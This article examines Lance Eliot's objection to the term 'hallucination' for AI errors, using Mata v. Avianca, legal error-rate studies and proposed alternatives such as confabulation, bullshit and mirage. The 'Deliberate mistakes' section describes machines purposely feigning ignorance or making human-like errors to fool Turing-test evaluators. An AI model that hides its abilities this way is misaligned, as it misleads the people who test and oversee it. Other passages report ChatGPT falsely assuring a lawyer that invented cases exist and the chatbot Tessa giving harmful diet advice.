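# Lance Eliot's objection to the word "hallucination" and to describing AI in human terms

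## Who Lance Eliot is and what "hallucination" means in AI

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the common name for output that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported, such as a reference to a court case or book that doesn't exist. The word usually refers to the output of large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from text to predict the next piece of text and produce answers that way. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this type. The word comes from medicine, where it means perceiving something that isn't there, and some researchers and writers think it a poor fit for software. Lance Eliot, an AI scientist and columnist for the business magazine Forbes, objects to the word and to the wider habit of describing AI in human terms.

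### Eliot's career and writing

According to a short biography at the National Law Review, a legal news publisher, Eliot is an AI scientist and consultant who advises law firms through his company, Techbrium, and his Forbes column has had more than 8.1 million views. The biography also lists a professorship at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI lab; a fellowship at Stanford; and earlier work as a technology executive, consulting partner and venture capitalist. Authors usually supply such biographies themselves, so the praise in it ("globally recognized", "groundbreaking") is weak evidence of his standing.

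Eliot's research papers are mostly about law. In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (August 2020), more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, he proposed a seven-level scale for software that does legal work, adapted from the car industry's scale for self-driving. Level 0 is paper and no software. Level 2 includes tools that predict how a case will end, Level 4 would be a system that handles one field of law unaided, and Level 6 would surpass human lawyers. Eliot marked Levels 4 and 5 "None As Yet". He wrote that the lack of a scale had allowed "misleading and at times outright false assertions by vendors", and he argued that the levels needed carefully worded names to make claims harder to inflate.

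So Eliot cared about loose language early, but in that paper he objected to exaggeration of how independently a product works. The same paper treats legal reasoning as a "cognitive act" that a computer might perform, and it requires an autonomous system to work as well as a person versed in the law, whatever technique the system uses. Eliot reused the scale that year in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) and *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* (2020), and discussed who may practise law in *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020).

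Eliot hosts a podcast for a wider audience, *AI & Law*, which had 101 episodes by May 2026, most of them six or seven minutes long. Its subjects include robot judges that explain their rulings and AI as a thirteenth juror. A July 2023 episode covers how "overinterpretation" by AI produces "legal nonsense".

More recently he has written often about mental health. In 2025 his newsletter, *AI For Mental Health*, ran posts on habitual or obsessive chatbot use and on scams that use AI impersonation. His Forbes columns of early 2026 cover similar topics. NaCTeM (2026), a British text-mining centre, noted one on open-source models built to give mental health advice, and a Stanford research group lists another on delusional conversations between people and chatbots. Readers of these columns are often people who might confide in a chatbot, so it matters a great deal for them what kind of thing is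 answering.

### How an LLM produces true and false statements

According to the University of Central Florida's (UCF) introduction to generative AI, a model in training predicts the next piece of text in a sequence, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts itself to improve the next prediction. It does this billions of times over books, articles and websites. Developers then use human feedback to bring the model's answers closer to what users want, as Roscoe (2025) explains in *Contrasting AI and Human Hallucinations*.

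Answering a question uses the same skill. The program feeds the user's prompt to the model, which computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$ is therefore a product of many small predictions:

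$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt},\, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This formula has no term for truth, which affects the output only indirectly, through the text the model learned from. A great many documents state that Paris is the capital of France, so "Paris" is by far the most likely continuation and the model gets the answer right. Legal writing contains an enormous number of citations, all in the same format: the names of the parties, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page, a court and a year. A model picks up that format easily, but the volume and page for an obscure ruling may appear in only a handful of documents, and the model may never have learned them. The same process that produced "Paris" can then produce a perfectly formatted citation with numbers that are merely plausible.

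A system can also give a false answer because its source is false. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025) uses the incident in *New sources of inaccuracy?* to argue that such errors differ from human misinformation because the system has no beliefs and no wish to deceive. Shao also argues that letting a model search the web or filtering its output reduces the errors but does not eliminate them while the model still works by predicting the next word. That may well be right, but it doesn't show how often the errors occur, and they could be very rare.

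### From prompt to sanction: Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example comes from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine".

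Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reproduces what Schwartz typed into ChatGPT. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It answered in general terms, reached the conclusion he wanted and cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Each of these requests called for text in the form of a court decision, and ChatGPT generated it.

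On 1 March 2023 a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the resulting brief, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked the brief for style but did not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed only excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT.

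The order's longest discussion concerns "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", an invented decision that carried the names of real appeal judges. It begins as a claim over the death of one man named Varghese and turns into the complaint of another, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Its docket number and law report citation belong to other cases, and it cites further decisions that do not exist. Another invented decision, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as precedent. These errors are roughly what one would expect from a system that adds one plausible phrase after another without checking any of it against court records.

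Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. This did not verify the case, because the model had produced the answer the same way it had produced the case. Schwartz later told the court he had realized that the chatbot was responding "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing".

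The lawyers eventually admitted that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions. On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them for bad faith, because they had stood by the cases after clear warnings. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for legal research.

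### How often it happens

*Hallucinating Law* (January 2024), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a systematic attempt to measure how often language models give false answers to legal questions. Researchers put more than 200,000 queries to each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The tasks ranged from naming the author of an opinion to judging whether two cases were in tension. On specific legal questions, the models gave false answers between 69% and 88% of the time, and Llama 2 did worst. When asked for a court's central ruling, they were wrong at least 75% of the time.

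The pattern of errors fits the account of prediction given above. The models did better on prominent Supreme Court cases than on district court cases, and better on rulings from the later twentieth century than on the oldest and newest ones. The researchers suggest that much-cited cases appear more often in the training text. The models also tended to accept false premises. A user who asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the ruling that established a right to same-sex marriage, might receive a reasoned explanation, although she had not dissented.

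The headline figure counts any answer that departs from the legal facts as a hallucination, so it includes wrong guesses about whether two cases conflict as well as invented cases. All three models are now several generations old, so the figure reflects the period around *Mata* and is a poor guide to current products.

Shao cites a newer and much lower figure from Volk and colleagues (2025), who questioned ChatGPT on scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus and found that only 0.6% of the academic references it gave were invented. Shao treats this as scattered evidence, and the 88% and 0.6% figures don't establish a trend, because the tasks differ as much as the models do. Next-word prediction should do best on well-documented science and close to its worst on minor case law.

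A low error rate also matters more when many people rely on the output. In November 2026 Stanford HAI reported that more than a third of that year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. The figure doesn't measure errors, but it gives an idea of how many filings now depend on someone checking them.

### Where the word came from

According to Roscoe, writing in a student journal at Berkeley, the word "hallucination" first appeared in English in 1572, in connection with "ghostes and spirites walking by nyght", and goes back through Latin to a Greek verb for wandering in the mind. In 1837 the French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol gave it roughly its modern medical meaning, a perception that seems compellingly real but has no outside stimulus. Many people now associate it with schizophrenia, since 60–70% of people with that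 diagnosis have hallucinations.

AI researchers first used "hallucination" around 2000, in a mostly positive sense, for software that sharpened a blurred picture or filled in a missing patch. The software was meant to supply detail that the original did not contain. With language models, the word came to mean a fault. By 2023 it was the leading name for their errors, and Dictionary.com recorded a 46% rise in searches for it over the previous year. At the end of 2023, the Chief Justice of the United States, John Roberts, used it in his annual report on the federal courts. In the *Mata* order, Castel had instead used words like "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent".

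The medical and technical meanings of "hallucination" overlap. In both, the content comes from inside the system rather than from the world, and it is presented with apparent conviction. Roscoe emphasizes this likeness, while putting the machine's "belief" in quotation marks. But an LLM produces statements, and it has no senses, so it has no perception to go wrong. Another difference matters more for anyone trying to guard against errors. A medical hallucination is a departure from ordinary perception, but a model produces a false citation while working in its ordinary way. Someone who takes the word to mean a temporary lapse in a sound mind will look for a malfunction that never happened.

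The word also covers errors that have little in common. Researchers sometimes distinguish "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent the input (as in a mistranslated sentence), from "extrinsic" ones, which add material the input never contained. The *Mata* cases were extrinsic, and a reader could not have caught them from the prompt alone.

### What "anthropomorphism" covers

Critics of the word "hallucination" often call it an example of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, such as understanding, feeling or intent, to something that is not human. In discussions of AI, anthropomorphism can refer to a figure of speech, a belief about the system, or a product designed to seem human, so the meaning of a criticism depends on which of these the critic has in mind.

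Describing AI in human terms is nearly impossible to avoid. Castel wrote that when Schwartz asked for cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Stanford HAI wrote that GPT-3.5 "tends to think" that Justice Joseph Story wrote more opinions than he did. One of Eliot's own podcast episodes, from May 2025, is titled "Getting AI To Think How Lawyers Think". Using these phrases doesn't show that a writer believes software has a mind.

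A belief is different because people act on it. Schwartz is an awkward example, because his first mistake was to take ChatGPT for a search engine, which didn't involve thinking of it as human. But he then questioned the chatbot about its honesty, and in his affidavit of May 2023 he said that it had "assured the reliability of its content", much as one might speak of a witness. It is hard to know how far he believed this, since Castel found his explanations shifting and contradictory.

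A chatbot says "I", apologises and keeps up an assured, friendly tone because its developers built and trained it to. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative manner make false output more persuasive. Shao concedes that this still needs testing, but points to Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that people judged information more credible when it came in the form of a conversation.

"Hallucination" is a figure of speech. Replacing it would protect users only if the word misleads them about what the system is doing, and chatbots would still refer to themselves as "I" after the change.

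## Eliot's objection and its place in his writing on risk

Eliot's reasons for objecting to "hallucination" are unconfirmed. The objection is attributed to him without a supporting quotation. His writing and remarks discussed below, from 2019 to 2024, do not include a case against the word, a replacement for it, or a comment on chatbots that claim to be sentient or that scheme against their users. They do show how he writes about machine thinking and intent and where he expects harm from AI to come from, and they are less consistent with a warning against human terms than one might expect.

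### Judging a machine by its answers

Eliot (2020), in *Turing Test and the Practice of Law*, asked how anyone would know that software could do legal work unaided. Without an accepted test, he expected vendors to call their products autonomous by whatever measure suited them, and researchers to have no way of telling how fast the field was progressing. He proposed adapting the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 test.

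In Turing's version, a questioner exchanges messages with two hidden participants, a person and a machine. The questioner can ask for a poem, a chess move or anything else, and at the end has to say which is the machine. If the questioner can't tell them apart, the machine counts as having matched human intelligence. Turing wanted to avoid an argument about what thinking is, so he looked only at the behaviour it produces. Eliot's version also disregards how the machine works, and he called the test "technology agnostic" for this reason. He left open whether a machine that passed would think the way people do, and suggested avoiding the question by saying that it mimics human thinking.

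The Turing test is an awkward starting point for anyone who wants to deny that LLMs understand what they write, because people who deny it usually point to how the models work, which the test doesn't measure. They can accept the test and still deny understanding only as long as no machine has passed. Eliot wrote in 2020 that none had passed an unrestricted test, and that the tournaments held in Turing's name had limited the time or the topics.

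Some critics hold that thinking requires a body as well as a mind. Eliot replied that if they are right, the machine will fail the test, because without a body it won't be able to demonstrate thinking. This reply holds only if anything thinking requires will show up in the answers. LLMs make that harder to rely on, because they learn to write fluently from text alone, and a questioner who sees only their writing can't easily tell whether they understand it.

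### What a test for legal software would require

Eliot divided the test into nine elements, including the questioner, the human participant, the queries, the rules and the observers, and set requirements for them at each of the seven levels on his scale. At Levels 0 to 2 the test doesn't apply, because the software has no autonomy to assess. At Level 3, where the software is partly autonomous, he allowed a loose version with minimal queries and rules, and a machine that passed would be rated "Notable" at best. Level 4 requires rigorous rules and experts in one field of law, and a pass counts only in that field. At Level 5 the questions must cover every field, since any gap would leave the conclusion in doubt.

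The restriction at Level 4 looks sensible given the uneven results that Stanford HAI later reported. A lawyer who tried a chatbot only on famous rulings would have overestimated it. Eliot also wrote that legal reasoning may depend on general intelligence, which would make such boundaries harder to draw because nobody could test legal reasoning on its own.

He stressed that the questioner has to be able to "understand and assess the answers", and thought an unqualified one would undermine the exercise. He also worried that a single questioner would be acting as prosecutor, judge and jury, and might be swayed by their own choice of questions. He suggested that several people could share the role.

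The scoring of the test gives another reason to care who asks the questions. Suppose, Eliot wrote, that the questioner simply tosses a coin. The machine then escapes detection half the time, whatever its ability. He proposed repeating the test, which does guard against a single lucky result: the chance that a coin-tosser names the wrong participant in all of $n$ rounds is

$$P(\text{wrong every time}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

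or about one in a thousand for ten rounds. But repetition can't distinguish a very good machine from a very bad questioner. An expert who truly can't tell the two participants apart will also be right about half the time. The score means something only if there is independent reason to think the questioner competent.

The invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* raise a similar problem. A questioner who looked up one of them, "Varghese", in a legal database would have caught the machine at once, while one who judged the text by its style might not have. Eliot noted that Turing's test has no established rules and dismissed a five-minute limit as too short for a proper inquiry. In a legal version of the test, the most important rules would probably be whether the questioner may check citations and for how long.

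Eliot proposed the test partly as a way to decide when software might practise law without a lawyer. But Turing's test measures resemblance to a person, so passing it might not show that the software gives the correct advice a client needs. A machine could pass while making the same kinds of mistakes as a human expert, at the same rate, and a much more accurate machine might fail because its accuracy showed that it was not human.

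### Deliberate mistakes

Eliot discussed a version of that last problem under the name "Artificial Stupidity". If the questioner asks for a calculation with a fifty-digit answer, a machine that gives all fifty digits reveals that it is a machine. To avoid this, Eliot wrote, it "might purposely act as though it only knows a few of the digits", or deliberately make a human-like error. This could backfire by making the machine look dim-witted or by exposing the attempt. He first wrote that a machine might be "devised to attempt trickery", which puts the decision with its developers, and then reported that some people leave the choice entirely to the machine.

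This passage is the closest the 2020 paper comes to discussing deceptive AI. Eliot treated the trick as a complication in running a test, not as a danger to the public, and the passage doesn't amount to a theory of scheming machines.

Eliot did not make the connection, but his example is still useful for thinking about the word "hallucination". The machine in his example has the correct answer and gives a wrong one in order to mislead. Nothing in the court's account of "Varghese" suggests that ChatGPT was holding back a genuine case. Both machines give a false answer, and behaviour in a single conversation can't establish or rule out an intent to mislead. That would take other evidence, such as how the developers trained the system or whether it gives the right answer when it has no reason to hide it.

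### Human terms in his own writing

Eliot himself uses human terms for machines. Eliot (2019) opened *AI Deep Personalization*, a column on self-driving cars, by asking "Does your car know you?" and answered that in "some relatively simple ways, it might". He then described spending five to ten minutes adjusting the seat and mirrors of a rental car in Palo Alto. In that setting, "know" may mean no more than storing a driver's preferences.

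In the 2020 paper, Eliot similarly wrote that both the person and the machine may give "whatever answers they wish to provide", and that imitating a human "might or might not be the intention per se of the AI". He was explaining a test that puts a person and a machine in the same position, so using the same verbs for both was natural. The phrases are therefore weak evidence that he thought software has wishes.

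He did pay attention to what words suggest. By 2020 he had replaced "interrogator", Turing's word for the questioner, with "inquirer", because the original could imply antagonism or carry other "definitional baggage". He also remarked that many people avoid Turing's own name for the test, the "imitation game", because the word "game" might make it seem trivial. These concerns were about the questioner and the seriousness of the test, though, and neither term credited a machine with a mind.

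Eliot (2023) discussed "overinterpretation" in a podcast episode released 17 days after the sanctions in *Mata*. The episode's one-line description mentions neither the case nor hallucination, so it does not show that he proposed the word as a substitute for "hallucination". Overinterpretation would also be a different fault from the one in *Mata*, since it would mean reading too much into a real statute or ruling, and ChatGPT had invented the rulings. As a replacement, the word would do little to remove the human comparison, because interpreting is something people do.

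Eliot's most direct statement about how these systems handle language came in a 2024 CBS News television report, *Can AI help fill the therapist shortage?* He said that AI can "in a sense mathematically and computationally figure out the nature of words" and how they relate to one another. He added that it draws on a vast array of data and then responds to what the user types. "Figure out" is a human phrase, but he qualified it by describing the process as calculation. The reporter's looser paraphrase, that AI "has the ability to pick up on nuances of conversation", gave a more human picture of AI than Eliot's own words did.

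In both the 2019 and 2024 remarks, Eliot uses an everyday verb and limits it with a phrase. This suggests that he is comfortable with human terms as long as he can qualify them, and there is no sign that this changed between the two dates. He might object to "hallucination" because it usually appears without a qualification, but that is a guess about his reasoning.

### Where he expects harm to come from

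In these works, Eliot's concerns about AI do not depend on machines having intentions. In the 2020 paper, he worried mostly about vendors who make "shallow assertions" of autonomy, and he proposed a test to hold such assertions to a standard. In a November 2023 episode, he predicted that lawyers would use AI to find legal loopholes, and that regulators and lawmakers would respond with more laws. The motive in that case comes from the people using the software. An episode that October was about the need to include dissenting court opinions in legal AI, which means that a system's quality depends partly on what its developers put into it.

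None of this is a full account of who should pay when an AI system causes harm. The 2020 paper discusses a related proposal by another scholar, Reinbold, to use the Turing test in patent law. Under that proposal, a machine that passed would count as "inventive AI", and its inventions would probably not qualify for a patent. A machine that failed would count as a tool under its user's control, and the user could patent the result. Eliot called the idea "intriguing" without endorsing it. Applying the same reasoning to harm would be unwelcome, because the more convincingly a product imitated a person, the easier it would be for the people behind it to argue that they weren't in control.

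Eliot also seems to have thought that lawyers could be too cautious about AI. His author page at the *Daily Journal*, a California legal newspaper, lists a column from 27 December 2022, four weeks after ChatGPT's release, titled "Lawyers wary of AI are missing the big picture". Newspapers often write their own headlines, so this is only a hint of his attitude.

A user's beliefs about the machine might matter most in mental health, and the CBS News report in which Eliot appeared includes a case of serious risk with no apparent intent behind it. The National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Sharon Maxwell, who had been in treatment for an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it could help. Tessa first offered coping skills, but then recommended eating fewer calories and measuring body fat with a skinfold caliper. Maxwell reported this to the association,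 which took Tessa down.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team behind Tessa, said they had built a closed system, which should have given only answers its programmers had anticipated. Her best guess was that Cass, the company that later took over the programming, had added generative features. Cass did not respond to CBS News, so the cause remains uncertain. If she is right, the important decision was to change the product, and responsibility would lie with those who made the change and those who kept offering the chatbot afterwards.

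"Hallucination" would be a poor description of Tessa's advice, as would most of its possible replacements, because the advice wasn't an invented fact. As Maxwell pointed out, most people would take it for normal diet tips, and it was dangerous because of who was asking. A user who knew that Tessa was software, with no understanding or intentions, could still have followed the advice and been harmed.

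The same report shows that a sympathetic reply can reveal little about what a system has detected. Jon LaPook, a doctor and CBS correspondent, posed as a depressed user of Woebot, a chatbot whose answers human writers prepare in advance. When he typed that he couldn't do anything about his problem now and would "jump that bridge" when he came to it, Woebot offered him helplines. When he typed only the phrase about the bridge, it didn't. Someone who took the first reply as proof that Woebot understood despair would expect it to notice the second message too. Whatever word people choose for software's mistakes, the warning against crediting it with understanding has a practical use, because a person in danger shouldn't count on the chatbot to realize it.

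## Other critics of the word and what they would say instead

### Imprecision and stigma

Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine at Aarhus University in Denmark, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a computing centre there, objected to "hallucination" in a 2023 editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they found the word imprecise and potentially stigmatizing to patients, and they suggested naming particular errors instead. Their examples from logic are "non sequitur" (a conclusion that doesn't follow) and "hasty generalization" (a conclusion from too few cases). They also asked GPT-3.5 for advice on alternatives. Their best argument is that a specific name helps engineers find the cause of an error and so make the model more reliable.

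The complaint about imprecision is fair. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports that published definitions vary and sometimes conflict. But researchers can keep the word and be more specific. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of medical research, distinguishes factual, input-conflicting, context-conflicting and citation hallucinations. "Citation hallucination" describes the invented *Varghese* decision better than either term from logic, because the problem was a nonexistent case rather than a bad inference.

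Some critics separately object that the word adds to the stigma patients face. The Psychological Society of South Africa's *When AI Meets Schizophrenia* (2026), written for World Schizophrenia Awareness Day, points out that people now use the same word for a chatbot's inventions and for "a real and often devastating symptom". In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) proposed "AI misinformation" instead because they worried about stigma for both patients and AI systems. The worry about AI systems is odd, since stigma can't hurt software. The concern for patients makes more sense, and it doesn't depend on how LLMs work. But clinicians' dislike of the word doesn't establish whether using it for AI worsens attitudes to patients, which would have to be tested empirically.

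### Confabulation

Several critics prefer "confabulation", the psychological term for producing false statements without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, reject "hallucination" because LLMs have no senses. Someone who confabulates builds an account from existing knowledge and context without noticing that the details are wrong. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) adds that a request for specific information can provoke confabulation. This fits *Mata*, where the invented cases appeared only after Schwartz asked for case law.

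The word "confabulation" avoids implying that AI perceives things, but it implies memory and belief instead. The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, quote a definition in which the person telling the story believes it. Smith and colleagues count it as an advantage that the word doesn't imply consciousness, but they also define it as the production of "a false memory". They deny wanting to humanize the software, yet they compare LLMs to the left half of a brain whose right half is damaged, with human supervisors doing the work of the damaged half. The change also does little about stigma, since confabulation is a symptom of dementia, brain injury and schizophrenia.

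A gap in memory may also be the wrong explanation. The medical review cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which more than 64% of hallucinations came from limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge, though it warns that the figure reflects one dataset.

According to the nuclear medicine paper, Farquhar and colleagues already use "confabulation" in a narrower sense, for output that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes unpredictably when someone repeats the question. A user can test for this by asking for the same citation ten times. The model is confabulating if it gives ten different volume numbers, but if it gives the same wrong number every time, the cause is probably something else, such as a false source. Using "confabulation" for every false answer would lose that distinction.

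### Bullshit

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit" in a 2024 journal article. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they contrast ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth's eyesight normally informs him about the world but has failed this time. They argue that ChatGPT only ever produces humanlike text, so it is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

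Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) had made a similar case a year earlier, though it granted that "confabulation" was the most suitable psychiatric term. When Schwartz told the court about ChatGPT's answers, he came close to Frankfurt's definition on his own. The main advantage of "bullshit" is that it warns people about the answers that look right.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to the 2024 article, describes that article's distinction between "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth, and "hard" bullshit, which involves an intent to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. The soft version is easier to defend, because software without intentions can't intend to be truthful, but it may apply too broadly. A pocket calculator is also indifferent to truth, yet nobody calls its answers bullshit, because it is reliable. Indifference alone therefore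 can't be the reason to distrust a chatbot. How far to trust one depends on how closely its output matches the facts, which varies with the subject.

Developers also work to improve accuracy, which Pantsar and Fabry count among the aims of training with human feedback. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that its Claude model appears to have internal circuits that make it decline to answer questions by default. Some invented answers occur when a familiar name switches those circuits off even though the model has too little information to answer. In such cases something has gone wrong with that particular answer, and the word "bullshit" obscures this because it applies to true and false answers alike.

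### Mirage

Anna Mills, a college writing instructor, and Nate Angell, who runs a communications company, propose the term "AI mirage". On an information labs podcast, Angell compared an AI system to a desert, which under certain conditions produces something that an observer may misread. A traveller who sees a mirage has nothing wrong with their eyes but wrongly concludes that there is water ahead. Similarly, ChatGPT produced a string of names and numbers, and Schwartz wrongly concluded that they referred to a real case. Angell also wants a separate word for wrong output, instead of putting everything in "one big undifferentiated basket", as "bullshit" more or less does.

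The proposal came from a scoring exercise. Mills collected more than 80 terms, mostly from replies to a December 2023 thread on X, and scored each from zero to three on seven criteria. These included whether the term avoids suggesting intent, whether it avoids suggesting conscious experience, and whether it is memorable. "Data mirage" and "misprediction" tied for first at 86%. Mills and Angell later dropped "data" because it implied that the data was at fault. The shortened term scored only 71%, level with "confabulation" and behind "hallucination" at 76%. "Bullshit" and "error" each scored 67%.

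"Hallucination" did so well because Mills gave it full marks on four other criteria besides intent, and one point for its link to training data. It got zero for suggesting conscious experience. The result therefore depends on how much that one criterion counts. If it counts $w$ times as much as each of the others, "hallucination" still has 16 points, while "AI mirage" has $12 + 3w$, and

$$12 + 3w > 16 \quad\text{when}\quad w > \tfrac{4}{3}$$

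So anyone who gives consciousness 1.5 times as much weight as the other criteria should prefer "AI mirage". These are one person's scores, and Mills invites others to change them. She also said that she and Angell came to value "mirage" because it emphasizes human judgment, which was not among her original criteria.

"Mirage" fits the rest of Schwartz's conversation poorly. When he asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. Someone fooled by a mirage misinterprets what they see, but Schwartz understood the reply correctly and it was false. Mirages also occur naturally, so the comparison leaves out the company that built ChatGPT.

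### Dropping mental metaphors altogether

Pantsar and Fabry think that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" all fail, and that looking for a better word of the same kind is a mistake. They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor explains an unfamiliar thing by matching its parts to those of a familiar one. Someone who says "I'm a little rusty today", for example, is treating the mind as a machine. Pantsar and Fabry hold that a metaphor fails if the two things are too unlike, if nobody can match their parts, or if the familiar thing is itself unclear.

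They argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word because researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious perceptions, and hallucination belongs to perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action. They say "confabulation" has no settled meaning either, and when it refers to memory, it requires seeming to remember one's own past. They also object that even "soft bullshit" implies a speaker with an agenda. Against "hard bullshit", they reply that being able to describe ChatGPT as if it had intentions doesn't show that it has any.

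The point about perception and action is the most convincing because it identifies exactly what doesn't match. The demand for likeness is harder to apply, since Pantsar and Fabry accept the comparison between minds and machines, which are also very different. They also say "life is hell" fails as a metaphor because hell is poorly defined, but most people would understand it.

They recommend plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong". Usama Fayyad, a computer scientist, similarly prefers "error" in Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, and compares a chatbot's errors to those of an economic forecast. But it isn't obvious which words count as plain. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that AI makes "mistakes", a word in Pantsar and Fabry's title. *Why Language Models Hallucinate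 (gemini-3.1-pro)* (2026), an AI-generated rewording of a research paper, goes further and replaces "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" with "factually incorrect token sequences with high statistical probability scores". The new phrase no longer suggests confidence, but few users would recognize it as a warning.

### What each word implies about *Varghese*

The table applies the main candidates to the decision that ChatGPT invented for Schwartz.

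| Word | What happened | Who seems to be at fault | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | ChatGPT perceived a case that wasn't there | Nobody, since people don't choose to hallucinate | Curing the model |
| Confabulation | ChatGPT filled a gap in its memory | Nobody, since there was no intent to deceive | Giving it the missing records |
| Bullshit | ChatGPT produced legal-sounding text regardless of truth | Whoever built it or passed the text on | Distrusting all of its output |
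| Mirage | Schwartz took a string of text for a case | Mainly Schwartz | Looking the case up |
| Invented citation | ChatGPT produced a reference to a case that doesn't exist | The phrase leaves this open | Looking the case up |

Avianca's lawyers exposed the problem by looking for the cases. "Mirage" and "invented citation" suggest that check most directly. "Confabulation" suggests connecting the chatbot to a legal database, which would probably help but wouldn't fully solve the problem.

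Mills objects that "hallucination" makes the problem sound curable, as if the model could take medication. Developers can still do something about it, and in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, Tshilidzi Marwala wants them to build models that signal how certain they are. Marwala thinks the word makes a predictable fault seem mysterious and so hides such practical measures. None of the words describes the bad faith for which Judge Castel punished the lawyers.

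### The case for keeping "hallucination"

The main defence of "hallucination" is that people already know what it means. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports doctors' objections but notes that academics and the public now commonly understand the term. Smith and colleagues concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. A familiar word is useful because warnings have to reach people who will never read about next-word prediction.

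The programmer Simon Willison made a blunter version of this argument in *Which of these two messages do you think is more effective?* He compared "ChatGPT will lie to you" with a longer message that rejects "lie" because it implies intent, tries "hallucinates" and then "confabulates", and finally rejects that too. "Lie" is the least accurate of the three words for that reason, but the short message makes it clear that users should check ChatGPT's answers.

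Some specialists keep "hallucination" while acknowledging its faults. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 used it with a footnote warning that it could suggest human traits and mislead people about how the model learns. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, because the word may make a product's weakness sound less like one. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao keeps the term because it separates AI errors from human misinformation.

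Words can also lose their old associations. Few people think of an infection when they hear of a computer virus. Pantsar and Fabry would answer that chatbots are a special case, because they converse like people and users may take a human term literally. This is plausible, but Pantsar and Fabry report no experiment comparing how readers respond to different words. "Hallucination" is probably good enough for a one-line warning. In a court filing or a bug report, "invented citation" is clearer, and the reader knows what to check.

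### Which arguments Eliot's objection needs

Eliot's own reasons remain unconfirmed, so only the outline of his objection can be compared with the other critics' arguments. He objects that "hallucination", like other human terms, credits software with understanding or intent. Fayyad, Marwala, and Pantsar and Fabry make the same argument. His objection doesn't depend on the argument about stigma, which would hold even if LLMs did have perceptions. It doesn't depend on the argument from Frankfurt either, because a model could be highly accurate and still understand nothing.

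Eliot's objection to describing AI in human terms, if applied consistently, also rules out "confabulation" and "hard bullshit", leaving "mirage" or plain description. His case that "hallucination" suggests intent is weaker than his case that it suggests understanding, because people don't hallucinate on purpose. Mills, who also wants to replace the word, gave it full marks for not suggesting intent.

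## Whether human terms hide risks or help people see them

In 2026 several critics argued that human terms for AI are harmful as well as inaccurate, because they lead people to trust software too much and to overlook the companies behind it. The opposing view is that these terms help people predict what the software will do, including when it is dangerous.

### The case against human terms

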